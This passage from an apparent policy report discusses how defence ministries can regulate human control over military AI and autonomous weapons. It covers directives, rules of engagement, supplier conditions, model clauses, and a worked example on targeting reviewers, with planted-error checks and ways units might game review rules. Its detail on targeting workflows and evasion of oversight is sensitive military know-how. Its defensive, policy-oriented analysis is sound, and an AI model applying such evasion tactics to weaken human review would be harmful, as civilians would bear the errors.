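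That effort produces a requirement someone can test. IEEE 7001, for example, turns the vague demand for "transparency" into levels from zero to five, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A buyer can ask for level three and have an engineer check the product. A defence standard could similarly require a targeting screen to show the date of every image behind a recommendation. Such a requirement might have been useful before the strike on the school in Minab.

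Engineers can measure whether the date is visible, but not whether the commander properly weighed the lives of townspeople against the value of some artillery shells. A standard on the human role can therefore cover the conditions for a good decision, such as the information on the screen and the time before the system acts, but must leave the decision itself to law and training.

IEEE standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. Armed forces are used to putting standards into contracts. The US military, for example, already requires equipment it buys to meet MIL-STD-1472, its own standard for designing displays, controls and warnings that people can use safely. A standard also reflects the views of the people who had time to write it, and companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings than campaign groups or small states can.

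### National directives

A defence ministry can set its own rules without waiting for any of these bodies. The best-known national rule on the human role is US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It applies to the department's own staff and forces, and it is the source of the American phrase "appropriate human judgement". Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgement.

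If the US Army wanted to develop the truck-hunting munition, officials would first have to classify it. If an operator selects each truck and the munition only homes in on it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no special review. If the munition searches a road and picks the trucks itself, it counts as autonomous.

An autonomous munition needs senior approval before formal development begins. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the proposal. They must be satisfied, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. The directive doesn't specify the period's length, so the forty minutes would come from the army's proposal.

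The project is then tested under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review it a second time before the army may field the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief. This time they also examine training, procedures and the operator's controls. Lawyers review the weapon before each of the two decisions.

These senior reviews have substantial exceptions. An autonomous system that people supervise does not need them when it defends a ship or base against a sudden or overwhelming attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, which may be common during a war.

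The directive has lasted through several administrations, but any of them could have changed it without a vote in Congress. Congress has added some protection by requiring the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report regularly on its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports help Congress notice if the department weakens the directive, but do not prevent it from doing so.

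Another limit is that the directive covers weapons, so the software that proposed the depot as a target would not go through these reviews.

The British rule is much broader. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, from office software to weapons, and to AI inside products the ministry buys. It turns five ethical principles from a 2022 policy into duties for people who run projects. One principle, "human-centricity", requires them to consider the effects of AI on everyone it may affect, including civilians. The publication also distinguishes "must" from "should", so project managers know which instructions are compulsory.

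A team that wanted to buy the depot software would start by identifying the AI in it and what it would be used for. The team would then assess the ethical and safety risks and record who was responsible for them. Projects with more serious risks need approval from more senior people, and the most serious cases go to ministers. Testing and monitoring continue after the software enters service. Each major part of the ministry also has a senior officer who answers for its responsible use of AI.

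The British approach covers the early phases of the targeting cycle that the American directive misses, but it depends heavily on the first assessment. A team that describes a target-finding program as a tool for sorting intelligence could give it a low rating, and the public would be unlikely to find out. The American directive leaves less room to underrate weapons this way, because a munition either selects its own targets or doesn't. A ministry could combine the two by using the British procedure for all AI and requiring senior review of software that proposes people or buildings for attack.

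Both rules work mainly by letting officials refuse to approve or fund a project that skipped a step. Staff who ignore the rules may also face discipline. A family in the town has no obvious way to enforce either rule.

### Rules of engagement

A directive is too general to guide a unit's use of the munition on a given day. Rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may use force in a particular operation, can do that. Tobias Vestner argues in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that they suit AI well because they combine legal, military and political considerations, and because commanders can change them as the situation changes.

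Military legal advisers usually write and manage these rules, often from templates such as NATO's. Soldiers may receive a simplified version on a card. Vestner suggests that the rules could define where and for which tasks operators may use an AI system, and the form of human control for each situation. They could also set time checks, or specify when an operator must report something unexpected to a superior or consult a lawyer.

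A rule for the truck-hunting munition might allow launches along one road between midnight and five in the morning, each lasting no more than forty minutes. A captain could approve a launch on the open stretch, but only a colonel could approve one within a kilometre of houses. If refugees appeared on the road, the captain would have to stop further launches and report to the colonel.

Rules of engagement can be more precise than any other form of guidance, partly because the people who write them know the conditions in which they will apply. They are also among the easiest to enforce. Soldiers have to follow them as orders, and in many armed forces a soldier who breaks them can face discipline or a court martial.

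The flexibility that Vestner values is also dangerous. A commander with the right authority can extend a time limit from forty minutes to four hours when the offensive slows, and because the change is kept secret from the enemy, the public doesn't learn of it either. Detailed rules can also be lax if the people who set them aren't careful, as the reported tolerance for Lavender's errors suggests. A ministry can reduce the risk by setting some limits in a directive, where a field commander can't relax them, and by requiring a written reason for every change to the others.

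Rules of engagement also come too late to change a weapon's design. For example, commanders cannot recall a launched munition that was built without a radio link.

### Purchase requirements and suppliers' conditions

If a ministry wants a recall function or a screen that shows the age of each image, it has to put that in the contract. It can also refuse to pay until the product passes a test. In A Coruña, the REAIM states agreed to promote including testing requirements in purchasing and linking each system to the uses it has been tested for. The second practice helps against brittleness, because a contract can name the conditions in which the vendor tested the model.

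A buyer has most influence before it signs a contract. Afterwards, changes cost money, and the supplier may own the data needed to check the model. A large customer can insist on access to test results and logs, but a small country buying a finished product may have to accept the supplier's terms or go without. Several small buyers could improve their chances by asking for the same terms.

Purchase requirements also don't govern the conditions in which people use the system. A company can deliver a screen that shows the date of every image, but it can't control whether the army gives an officer ten seconds or ten minutes to look at it.

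Suppliers of AI models can also set terms, and they commonly publish conditions that ban certain uses. They may know better than their customers where a model is unreliable. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department tested how well a supplier can uphold such conditions against a powerful buyer.

The department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic was willing to support most military uses of its Claude model but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

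Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable. Officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

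Both sides had a point. Congress and the courts can hold a defence secretary to account, and software companies are unelected. But limiting use to what is "lawful" is a weak restriction where the law does not specify how much human control is required, and a manufacturer that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. The war against Iran began the next day, and US forces reportedly still used Claude through the Maven system.

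Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law. A supplier that insists on its conditions may therefore face months of uncertainty, even if it has a strong legal case.

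OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the order against Anthropic. The contract language it published bars the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract refers to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. This condition is easier for a military customer to accept because it largely repeats the customer's own rule. It also rules out fewer uses than Anthropic's condition did, because the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

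Neither company's condition on weapons would have made much difference at the depot. Software that proposes a building to a targeting board is not an autonomous weapon, so the board could have used either company's model. A company may also be unable to see how customers use its model on a classified network. A supplier can set conditions that block uses it considers reckless, at least until the customer finds another supplier, but such conditions are a poor substitute for public rules on how officers check targets.

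### Matching the form to the purpose

A ministry with no existing guidance should probably write a directive first, because the other national forms of guidance can then refer to it. Buyers can copy its requirements into contracts, and military lawyers can keep rules of engagement within its limits.

Each limit should then go where someone can act on it. A requirement for a recall function or a dated image belongs in the purchase contract, and also in a technical standard if several countries want the same thing. A requirement that a colonel approve attacks near houses belongs in the rules of engagement, because it depends on the place. The directive should contain the limits that ought to hold even when the fighting is going badly, such as a ban on fielding a system before the force has tested its own operators on it.

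An expert manual is the better choice where armed forces disagree about what existing law requires, or where their lawyers keep facing the same unanswered question. Sponsors who want governments to adopt the answers should involve them from the start, as in the Montreux model. If governments are avoiding the question, independent experts can at least give them a precise answer to consider, as they did with sovereignty in cyberspace.

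Political commitments do least to change what happens in a targeting cell. They are useful for agreeing on vocabulary, exchanging experience, and giving officials in a reluctant ministry a text to cite to their superiors. A government that organises one should ask signatories for a small promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing their directives by a certain date. People disagree about whether such commitments help bring about a treaty or reduce the pressure for one, but published directives would at least show which states had done more than sign.

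## Drafting a rule on the human role

Once a ministry has chosen a directive, an order or a contract, someone has to write the rule it will contain. An inspector couldn't tell whether a unit had complied with "Personnel shall exercise appropriate human judgement over every target", though few officers would object to it.

In 2013 a British defence minister promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval, as a small technical step that would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law. The two statements are compatible only if setting up the mission counts as control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out this ambiguity and called for a stricter standard, "meaningful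 human control" over individual attacks.

### Three accounts of control

The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article on legal review, listed three requirements for meaningful control. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a system suggested a particular object. The operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for what happens.

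A person's action is worth little if they lack the information. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo from later that year, described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but adds nothing to the decision. A longer Article 36 paper (2016) added predictable, reliable and transparent technology to the list, along with the chance to intervene in time.

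The group left the word "meaningful" undefined on purpose, so that states would have to work out its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that made it easier for states to talk to each other, but they also wanted to fill it with something more precise. An officer on shift certainly needs something more precise. A clause based on Article 36's list might read as follows (this and the other model clauses in this section are invented):

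> Before each attack, the operator shall know why the system proposed the target, which civilians and civilian objects are nearby, and what the weapon will do there. The operator shall then start the attack by a deliberate act.

The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) started from a different problem, which is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where, because its surroundings trigger it. Their report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), sorts the possible remedies into three groups. People can limit the weapon itself, for example its types of target, range and running time. They can control the environment by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships or putting up barriers and warning signs. Or they can supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

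These measures can partly make up for each other. If jamming rules out a radio link to the truck-hunting munition, the commander could close the road to civilians and shorten the flight. Boulanin and colleagues tried combinations in fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that probably no single combination suits every situation. Their general test is that users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that environment and must exercise their own judgement and intent in each specific attack.

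> The commander shall combine limits on the weapon, control of the area and human supervision to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in each attack.

The third account comes from philosophy. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a theory of when people are morally responsible for their everyday actions, and arrived at two conditions. The first, which they call "tracking", is that the system's behaviour must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, the system should register children at the target if and only if they are there.

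A system can give correct answers and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Software that had learned to recognise ammunition depots by the army lorries parked outside could similarly mistake a bakery that supplies a barracks for a depot.

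The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the system is better than it is. Then nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

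> The force shall not use the system until tests show that its proposals change when facts relevant to the lawfulness of an attack change. The force shall name a person who understands the system's limits and has accepted responsibility for its use.

This account allows for control at a distance. Some scholars insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think this is always necessary, although they judged that the robots of 2018 would fail their test if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They also separate control from good conduct, so a rule on the human role can't replace the rules on who may be attacked. For example, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

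The philosophical account is the hardest to turn into instructions. Three years after it was published, *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to satisfy the account's two conditions in practice. The account is still useful to a ministry buying software or planning training, because it focuses on what the software has learned and who understands it. Article 36's list is better for reviewing a proposed target, and the ICRC–SIPRI scheme is better for a weapon that nobody can reach after launch.

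### Which systems and decisions to cover

A rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover the software that proposed the depot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest judging a system by what it does, not by what its owner calls it. They would apply stricter oversight if the system needs machine learning to work, if the machine learning brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and if the system contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

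This test covers a program like Lavender as well as a drone that picks its own targets. It leaves out older weapons that follow simple rules, such as the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s munition that homes in on radar. The reasoning is that such weapons behave predictably. But a predictable weapon can still strike after the situation has changed, so a ministry that wants one rule for both AI systems and older weapons might cover "any system that proposes, ranks or selects people or objects for attack".

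It would be a mistake to exempt systems whose choices a person approves, because the exemption would also cover systems whose users approve without deliberating. Boulanin and colleagues discuss two forms of human approval. In one, the user picks from a list the system offers. In the other, the system selects a target and the user approves the attack. Both can count as remote control if the user deliberates, but if the user only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the systems become autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

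A few added words can also change what a rule covers. In the final session of the Geneva expert group, delegates discussed excluding a weapon from the definition of autonomous weapons if people had determined its specific target. Someone had added the words "and the moment of engagement". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate wanted to delete them, arguing that the essential question was who had determined the target. The added words would make a munition sent after one identified truck count as autonomous if it waited for the truck to leave a village before striking, even though waiting may be safer.

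The drafter also has to decide what counts as one decision. The law of armed conflict requires people to judge each "attack", but an attack may include several strikes on several objects. The advocacy group Article 36 warned in 2016 that forces with autonomous weapons might interpret the word so broadly that one legal judgement covered a whole operation. A commander assessing an attack that lasts forty minutes on one road can take account of the school bus at eight o'clock, but can't do so for one that lasts a week across a province, even if the expected results look acceptable overall. A clause can prevent this by requiring a new decision for each launch, or for each building, vehicle or person.

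Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) takes the broadest approach to scope. Its proposed treaty opens with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force", so it covers conduct rather than a category of machine. Drafters would not have to predict future technology, and the duty would apply to the police as well as the army. The drawback for a ministry is that a project manager needs to know on the first day whether the rule applies to a particular product, and a general duty may not make that clear. A rule can open with the general duty and then list the functions it covers.

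### Who holds the duty

The duty has to fall on people because machines can't hold one. Article 36 argues that a program that attacks certain heat patterns only carries out a process, and that the commander who predicts its results applies the law.

That still leaves many people, of whom the commander is the obvious choice, having the authority to approve or cancel. But a procedure can require commanders to assess a weapon without making them able to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a daunting list, by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The general would need to know whether the weapon could comply with the law on that battlefield, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

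Developers should therefore have a duty of their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the commander with an airline pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will let them do their job, and the designers should make that check possible. A rule could require the supplier of the depot software to disclose the conditions in which the model performs badly and to give the force a version it can test.

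*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes settling responsibility earlier, through "advance control directives" that people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system. This suits the truck-hunting munition because people may be unable to contact it after launch. The officer who approves the area and the time limit would accept responsibility for them in writing beforehand.

Reviewers also need a duty, but it should cover only looking properly at the evidence in front of them. The commander and the ministry decide how many reviewers are on shift and how many proposals arrive. If a rule named only the reviewer, the most junior person would take the blame for a shortage that others created.

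### What that person must know

Article 36's phrase "adequate contextual information" is a good start, but "adequate" has the same weakness as "appropriate". A drafter can replace it with specific facts.

One of those facts is what else the system might mistake for a target. Article 36's 2013 memo discusses artillery shells that search a small area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and attack the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could give off similar heat. The group asked what research governments had done on such false matches. A clause could require the supplier to test for them and give the commander the results, so that anyone planning to fire the shells at a road would know which civilian vehicles they can't distinguish from combat vehicles.

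Information about who is near a target goes out of date, so a clause can also set a maximum age for images, perhaps 48 hours for a building in a town, and require a new check if the attack is delayed beyond that.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control. People don't have to understand the model's mathematics. For a reviewer, functional understanding could mean predicting how the software will respond to a few realistic cases. An instructor can test this by showing the reviewer two pictures of the same depot, one with a playground next door, and asking whether the software's harm estimate will change. If the software ignores playgrounds, a reviewer who expects the estimate to rise isn't ready to use it.

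### Time and authority: an invented example

Suppose a targeting unit uses software that proposes 120 targets during a 12-hour shift. The three reviewers on duty have 36 hours between them, which leaves 18 minutes of one reviewer's time for each proposal. These figures are invented.

A clause that asks for "appropriate human judgement" would allow the reviewers to use the full 18 minutes. It would also allow them to spend only 20 seconds on each proposal, which is the disputed figure from Gaza. At that rate, one reviewer could approve all 120 in 40 minutes. The clause gives an inspector no basis for preferring one practice to the other.

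Suppose the rule requires two independent reviews of at least 15 minutes each. Every proposal then takes at least 30 person-minutes, so the unit can handle at most 72 in a shift. An inspector can check this with a staff list and a clock.

In this hypothetical example, 10% of the proposals are wrong, reviewers never reject a correct one, and either reviewer can stop a proposal. The table compares the average results when each reviewer catches 50% or 80% of the errors.

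| | 120 proposals, one review | 72 proposals, two independent reviews | 72 proposals, two reviewers who miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Errors approved if each reviewer catches 50% | 6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Errors approved if each reviewer catches 80% | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Errors as a share of approved targets, at 50% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Errors as a share of approved targets, at 80% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

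With weak reviewers, the precise rule reduces the number of wrong targets approved per shift from 6 to 1.8. More than half of that improvement comes from considering fewer targets. The rest depends on the second reviewer catching errors the first one missed. If both work from the same outdated map, they will miss the same errors, and an approved target is as likely to be wrong as with one review.

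The rule has a military drawback, because about 43 of the 48 proposals that nobody has time to review would be valid targets. A commander who wants all 120 reviewed needs five people instead of three. Even the limit of 72 is optimistic, because each reviewer would have to complete 48 reviews without a break. If each reviewer rests for two hours, the maximum falls to 60.

Real reviewers also reject some correct proposals, and adding a second reviewer makes this more common. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of valid targets, two independent reviewers would together reject 19%. That may be acceptable when the software proposes attacks. For software that warns of civilians nearby, the rule should instead require two people to agree before the unit ignores a warning.

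Reviewers need authority as well as time. The rule should let them reject a proposal on their own and require a superior who overrules them to give a reason. For a weapon already in flight, using that authority also depends on the equipment. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the machine's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If a stop order takes two minutes to arrive and the munition strikes thirty seconds after finding a truck, the operator can't stop the attack even when authorized to do so.

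#### Obeying the rule and defeating its purpose

A unit under pressure could obey the 15-minute rule and still approve 120 targets. The simplest way would be to call two clerks "reviewers". That would give it five reviewers with 3,600 minutes between them, exactly enough for 120 double reviews. The unit could also treat each pair of targets as one proposal. That would require only 60 double reviews, which take 1,800 minutes and leave time to spare.

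Other methods would not show up in the totals, and they would not break a rule that specifies only the number and length of the reviews. A reviewer could open a file, answer emails for 14 minutes and then click "approve". The second reviewer could ask the first what they had decided. Both could read only the software's summary. A commander could complain about every rejection until the reviewers stopped making any.

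Better drafting would prevent some of it. The rule can define who is qualified and require units to count every building, vehicle or person separately, hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second, and have a source that the software didn't produce. But each addition gives busy people another formality to complete, and a determined unit will find something the rule doesn't cover.

A more direct check is to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Inspectors could plant wrong proposals among the real ones, with a technical block to keep the planted ones from reaching a weapon. Twenty planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish the two kinds of reviewer in the table. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors should find about 16, while one who catches 50% has less than a 1% chance of finding 16 or more. Inspectors should also track how often reviewers reject valid proposals, since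 someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and inspectors can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Still, a unit can't pass this test by leaving files open, and untrained clerks would probably fail it.

### Limits on the system

Some mistakes are too hard to catch in the time available, so a drafter may prefer to rule out certain uses. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two additions to the Geneva text. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are designed or used so that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" triggers them, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would add to the measures on human control a provision that the use of autonomous weapons "is restricted to military objectives by nature".

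The first proposal closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, a definition that states already know how to apply. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects a soldier who surrenders or is wounded, even if this happens a moment before the strike. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues reached the milder conclusion that weapons aimed at people would probably need close human supervision in all circumstances.

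The truck-hunting munition would be lawful under the first proposal, even though it might kill the driver, because its target profile describes a vehicle. The second proposal would restore a limit that the Geneva text had lost by July. It would let the munition attack an armoured ammunition carrier but not a hired furniture van, which is a military objective only while it carries shells. An enemy could exploit this limit by moving shells in furniture vans. The force could still attack those vans with a weapon that a person aims, though somewhat less quickly and conveniently.

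Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on systems that target people, but part of its reasoning is different. It argued in its 2020 treaty proposal that choosing people as targets by data such as weight, heat or sound violates their dignity and may reproduce bias by age, race or gender. This objection would remain even if the sensors became very accurate, while the ICRC's argument about surrender would weaken if a machine could reliably recognise when someone is surrendering.

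In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked for a further ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgement and control. It thought the particular phrase mattered less than having an explicit prohibition. For a drafter the phrase matters a good deal. An inspector can look at a target profile and see whether it describes people, but can't identify a system that "inherently lacks" control until someone has decided how much control is enough. The ICRC's wording is therefore easier to enforce, though it would permit an uncontrollable weapon as long as it attacked only tanks. (The existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit might catch that one.)

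By September, Human Rights Watch was willing to leave the ban on targeting people to treaty negotiations, according to its statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Its more immediate concern was to link the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece also preferred the original wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted "control and human judgment" because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control. A ministry drafting its own rule can avoid this dispute by writing "a person shall control".

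A ban also needs a clause on existing stocks. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE (2025), the Geneva expert group, would have let states keep unlawful autonomous weapons only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the smallest quantity necessary. Without such an exception, an army could not practise defending itself against a weapon its enemy still has.

#### The case for flexible wording

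The United States objects to any fixed threshold. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) recounts that US delegates refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function a single weapon is performing. A system that defends a base against drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. They also argued that rigid rules would handicap a force against enemies who ignore them.

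The first of these arguments is strong. A 15-minute review would be useless on a ship with a missile a minute away, and the ICRC–SIPRI scenarios also suggested that no single combination of measures suits every case. But this is an argument against one numerical limit for all weapons, not against having a force set a limit for each weapon and record its reasons. A rule can require the force to set these limits and let people who know each system choose them.

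"Good faith" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a reviewer who sincerely trusts bad software and approves each of its proposals in 20 seconds is acting in good faith. The word "care" helps, since a sincere person can still be careless, but an inspector would need a way to measure how much care is enough. Although the Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to the American position, it concludes that flexible wording needs to be backed by minimum review protocols, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control for high-risk functions.

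Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise both camps because neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate human judgment" comes with measurable criteria. They would add performance benchmarks for particular tasks, tests in unfamiliar conditions, and monitoring after the system enters service. They also favour an outright ban on AI systems that give orders to human soldiers, a case the Geneva text doesn't address.

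### What to record

An inspector can't check the 15-minute rule without records. For each proposal, the log should include the software's version and recommendation, the evidence on the screen and how old it was. It should also include when each reviewer opened and closed the file, and what each concluded before they could compare notes. If the commander overruled a rejection, the log should include the reason.

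One useful entry is a sentence in the reviewer's own words on what supports the attack apart from the software's recommendation. An investigator can learn far more from "Fresh tyre tracks and crates at the east door, image from this morning" than from a ticked box. If the same sentence appears under forty different targets, the reviewer may not have assessed each one individually.

For the munition, the important entries come before launch. They record who set the forty-minute limit and the target profile, what those people knew about traffic on the road, and whether anyone changed the settings afterwards. In its September statement, Human Rights Watch described one measure in the Geneva draft as an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. A record of every change and who made it would let a force show that it had complied with that measure.

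The log should also include results. Boulanin and colleagues include an assessment after each use of an autonomous weapon, so the force can learn from it. If later images show that the "depot" was a school, someone should record that beside the original proposal. Otherwise the unit will never find out its real error rate, and the 10% in the example will stay a guess.

Software updates complicate these comparisons. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the American directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review after "substantial" model updates but doesn't define the term. A stricter rule could require a short test after every update, using the same proposals each time, and a full review if the results change by more than a stated amount.

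Somebody outside the unit has to read the records, because a commander under pressure to approve more targets shouldn't also decide whether the reviews are good enough. An inspector-general or a military lawyer from another command could take a random sample each month and follow a few proposals from the first sensor image to the strike. The inspectors can hold the same clearances as the unit, so secrecy doesn't prevent this. The ministry could then publish totals, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, without revealing any target.

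Records can also do harm. Reviewers who expect every rejection to be examined may approve more, and those who fear blame for a bad approval may reject valid warnings along with bad proposals. The sample should therefore include both approvals and rejections. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the related point that tracing should mainly ensure that someone along the chain is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, and only secondarily help investigators find who was responsible.

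### Whether the duty binds

In a war, people would soon stop following a rule that had no exceptions. The drafter should decide in advance which attacks the 15-minute rule covers, who can suspend it and for how long. Planned attacks on buildings could always require two reviews. Defence against incoming missiles could follow separate limits that people set beforehand. For cases in between, the commander could shorten the reviews for a single shift, but would have to give a written reason, which would go to the inspectors the next day.

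Some clauses look binding but depend entirely on another document. One example is the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract with the US defence department, as the peace organisation WILPF quotes it. The clause requires human control only where another rule does. A drafter can avoid this problem by stating the duty in full, even if that repeats a directive.

A binding rule can combine vague and precise wording. Human Rights Watch points out that Additional Protocol I works this way. One article sets the general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and later articles spell out particular precautions. The general duty helps lawyers interpret the details and closes loopholes that the details leave open. Applied to the invented unit, the method might produce this:

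> (1) The commander shall provide enough qualified reviewers, time and evidence to recognise and reject wrong proposals before an attack. (2) Two qualified reviewers shall each spend at least 15 minutes examining the evidence for each building, vehicle or person proposed for a planned attack. The evidence shall include an image less than 48 hours old. Neither reviewer shall know the other's conclusion. (3) Either reviewer may reject a proposal. Only the commander may overrule a rejection, and the commander shall record the reason. (4) If the reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in any month, the commander shall reduce the number of proposals per shift until they catch at least 80%.

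Under this version, the commander can't use the two clerks because they aren't qualified, and bundling objects doesn't help because each one needs its own reviews. If the unit finds another workaround, an inspector can still cite the first paragraph. The rule could let commanders make the numbers stricter but allow only the ministry to relax them.

The 80% level is the weakest part of the rule. No public evidence shows what a trained reviewer can achieve with real targeting software, so the ministry would be guessing at first. It could test reviewers with planted errors for a few months before enforcing paragraph 4, then set the level based on how its best-staffed shifts performed.

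## Collecting good practice from those who build, buy and use the systems

The 80% target in the invented rule was a guess, because the people who could correct it work in armed forces and companies, and few of them attend the talks in Geneva. Several research groups have tried to collect what these people know. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that they are also worth studying because they are already making rules, mostly without intending to.

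### How practice makes norms

Bode argues that practice settles how much human control is enough when international texts do not specify it. Engineers decide which tasks the machine takes over, crews learn to do the rest, and commanders get used to the result. If many armed forces do the same for decades, that level of control becomes a social norm, a shared and often unspoken understanding of what is appropriate, without anyone having to choose it.

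Her evidence comes from AutoNorms, a project she led with funding from the European Research Council. She and her colleagues used public sources to study three kinds of system.

Air defence is the oldest example, and 89 states have such systems. Designers began automating them in the 1960s because crews seemed too slow to stop low-flying anti-ship missiles. In the French Crotale system, for example, software handles detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. Bode finds that automation left operators with a smaller but harder job. They may have little to do for long periods and then have to make sense of a complex machine within seconds. The project drew on five disasters: the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire accidents in Iraq in 2003.

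Loitering munitions, like the truck-hunting one in the earlier example, circle an area until they find a target. The anti-personnel models that the project examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the situation can change a lot between launch and strike. Most manufacturers say a person is in or on the loop, but many models seem able to attack without one. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used the Turkish Kargu-2 to attack militias autonomously. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, though it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes.

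Decision-support systems do part of the analysis that leads up to an attack, and the faster they work, the less time people have for their own part. The best-reported cases are the American Project Maven and the systems used in Ukraine and Gaza. Bode concludes from all three kinds of system that states have come to accept a reduced form of human control.

AutoNorms provides good evidence that automation has made operators' work harder, but weaker evidence that states consider the result appropriate. A navy may accept a few seconds of human review before firing at an incoming missile, because a longer review could lose the ship, and still reject such a short review for an attack on a building. Five disasters show how control can fail but not how often, and in the 1988 case the crew disregarded correct output from the machine. Bode also treats the best-reported decision-support systems as representative,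 although journalists are more likely to investigate controversial ones.

A government rule that set the lower standard would be more convincing evidence. The American directive on autonomous weapons comes close, since it doesn't require senior review for supervised systems that defend ships and bases. This exemption may reflect a reasonable judgement about urgent defence, but it shows how a decades-old practice can become part of a written rule.

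Bode wants governments to choose the standard openly, starting with what each person is there to do. An officer might be there to correct the machine's mistakes, to stop it in an emergency, to slow the process down, to answer for the outcome or to protect human dignity. These jobs need different conditions. For example, an officer needs independent evidence to correct mistakes, but mainly a working stop button for emergencies.

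### From interviews to a toolkit

AutoPractices, a follow-up project that ran from June 2024 to December 2025, was based on the idea that better practice might raise the standard of control if careless practice can lower it. Its procedure is simple enough for a defence ministry to copy.

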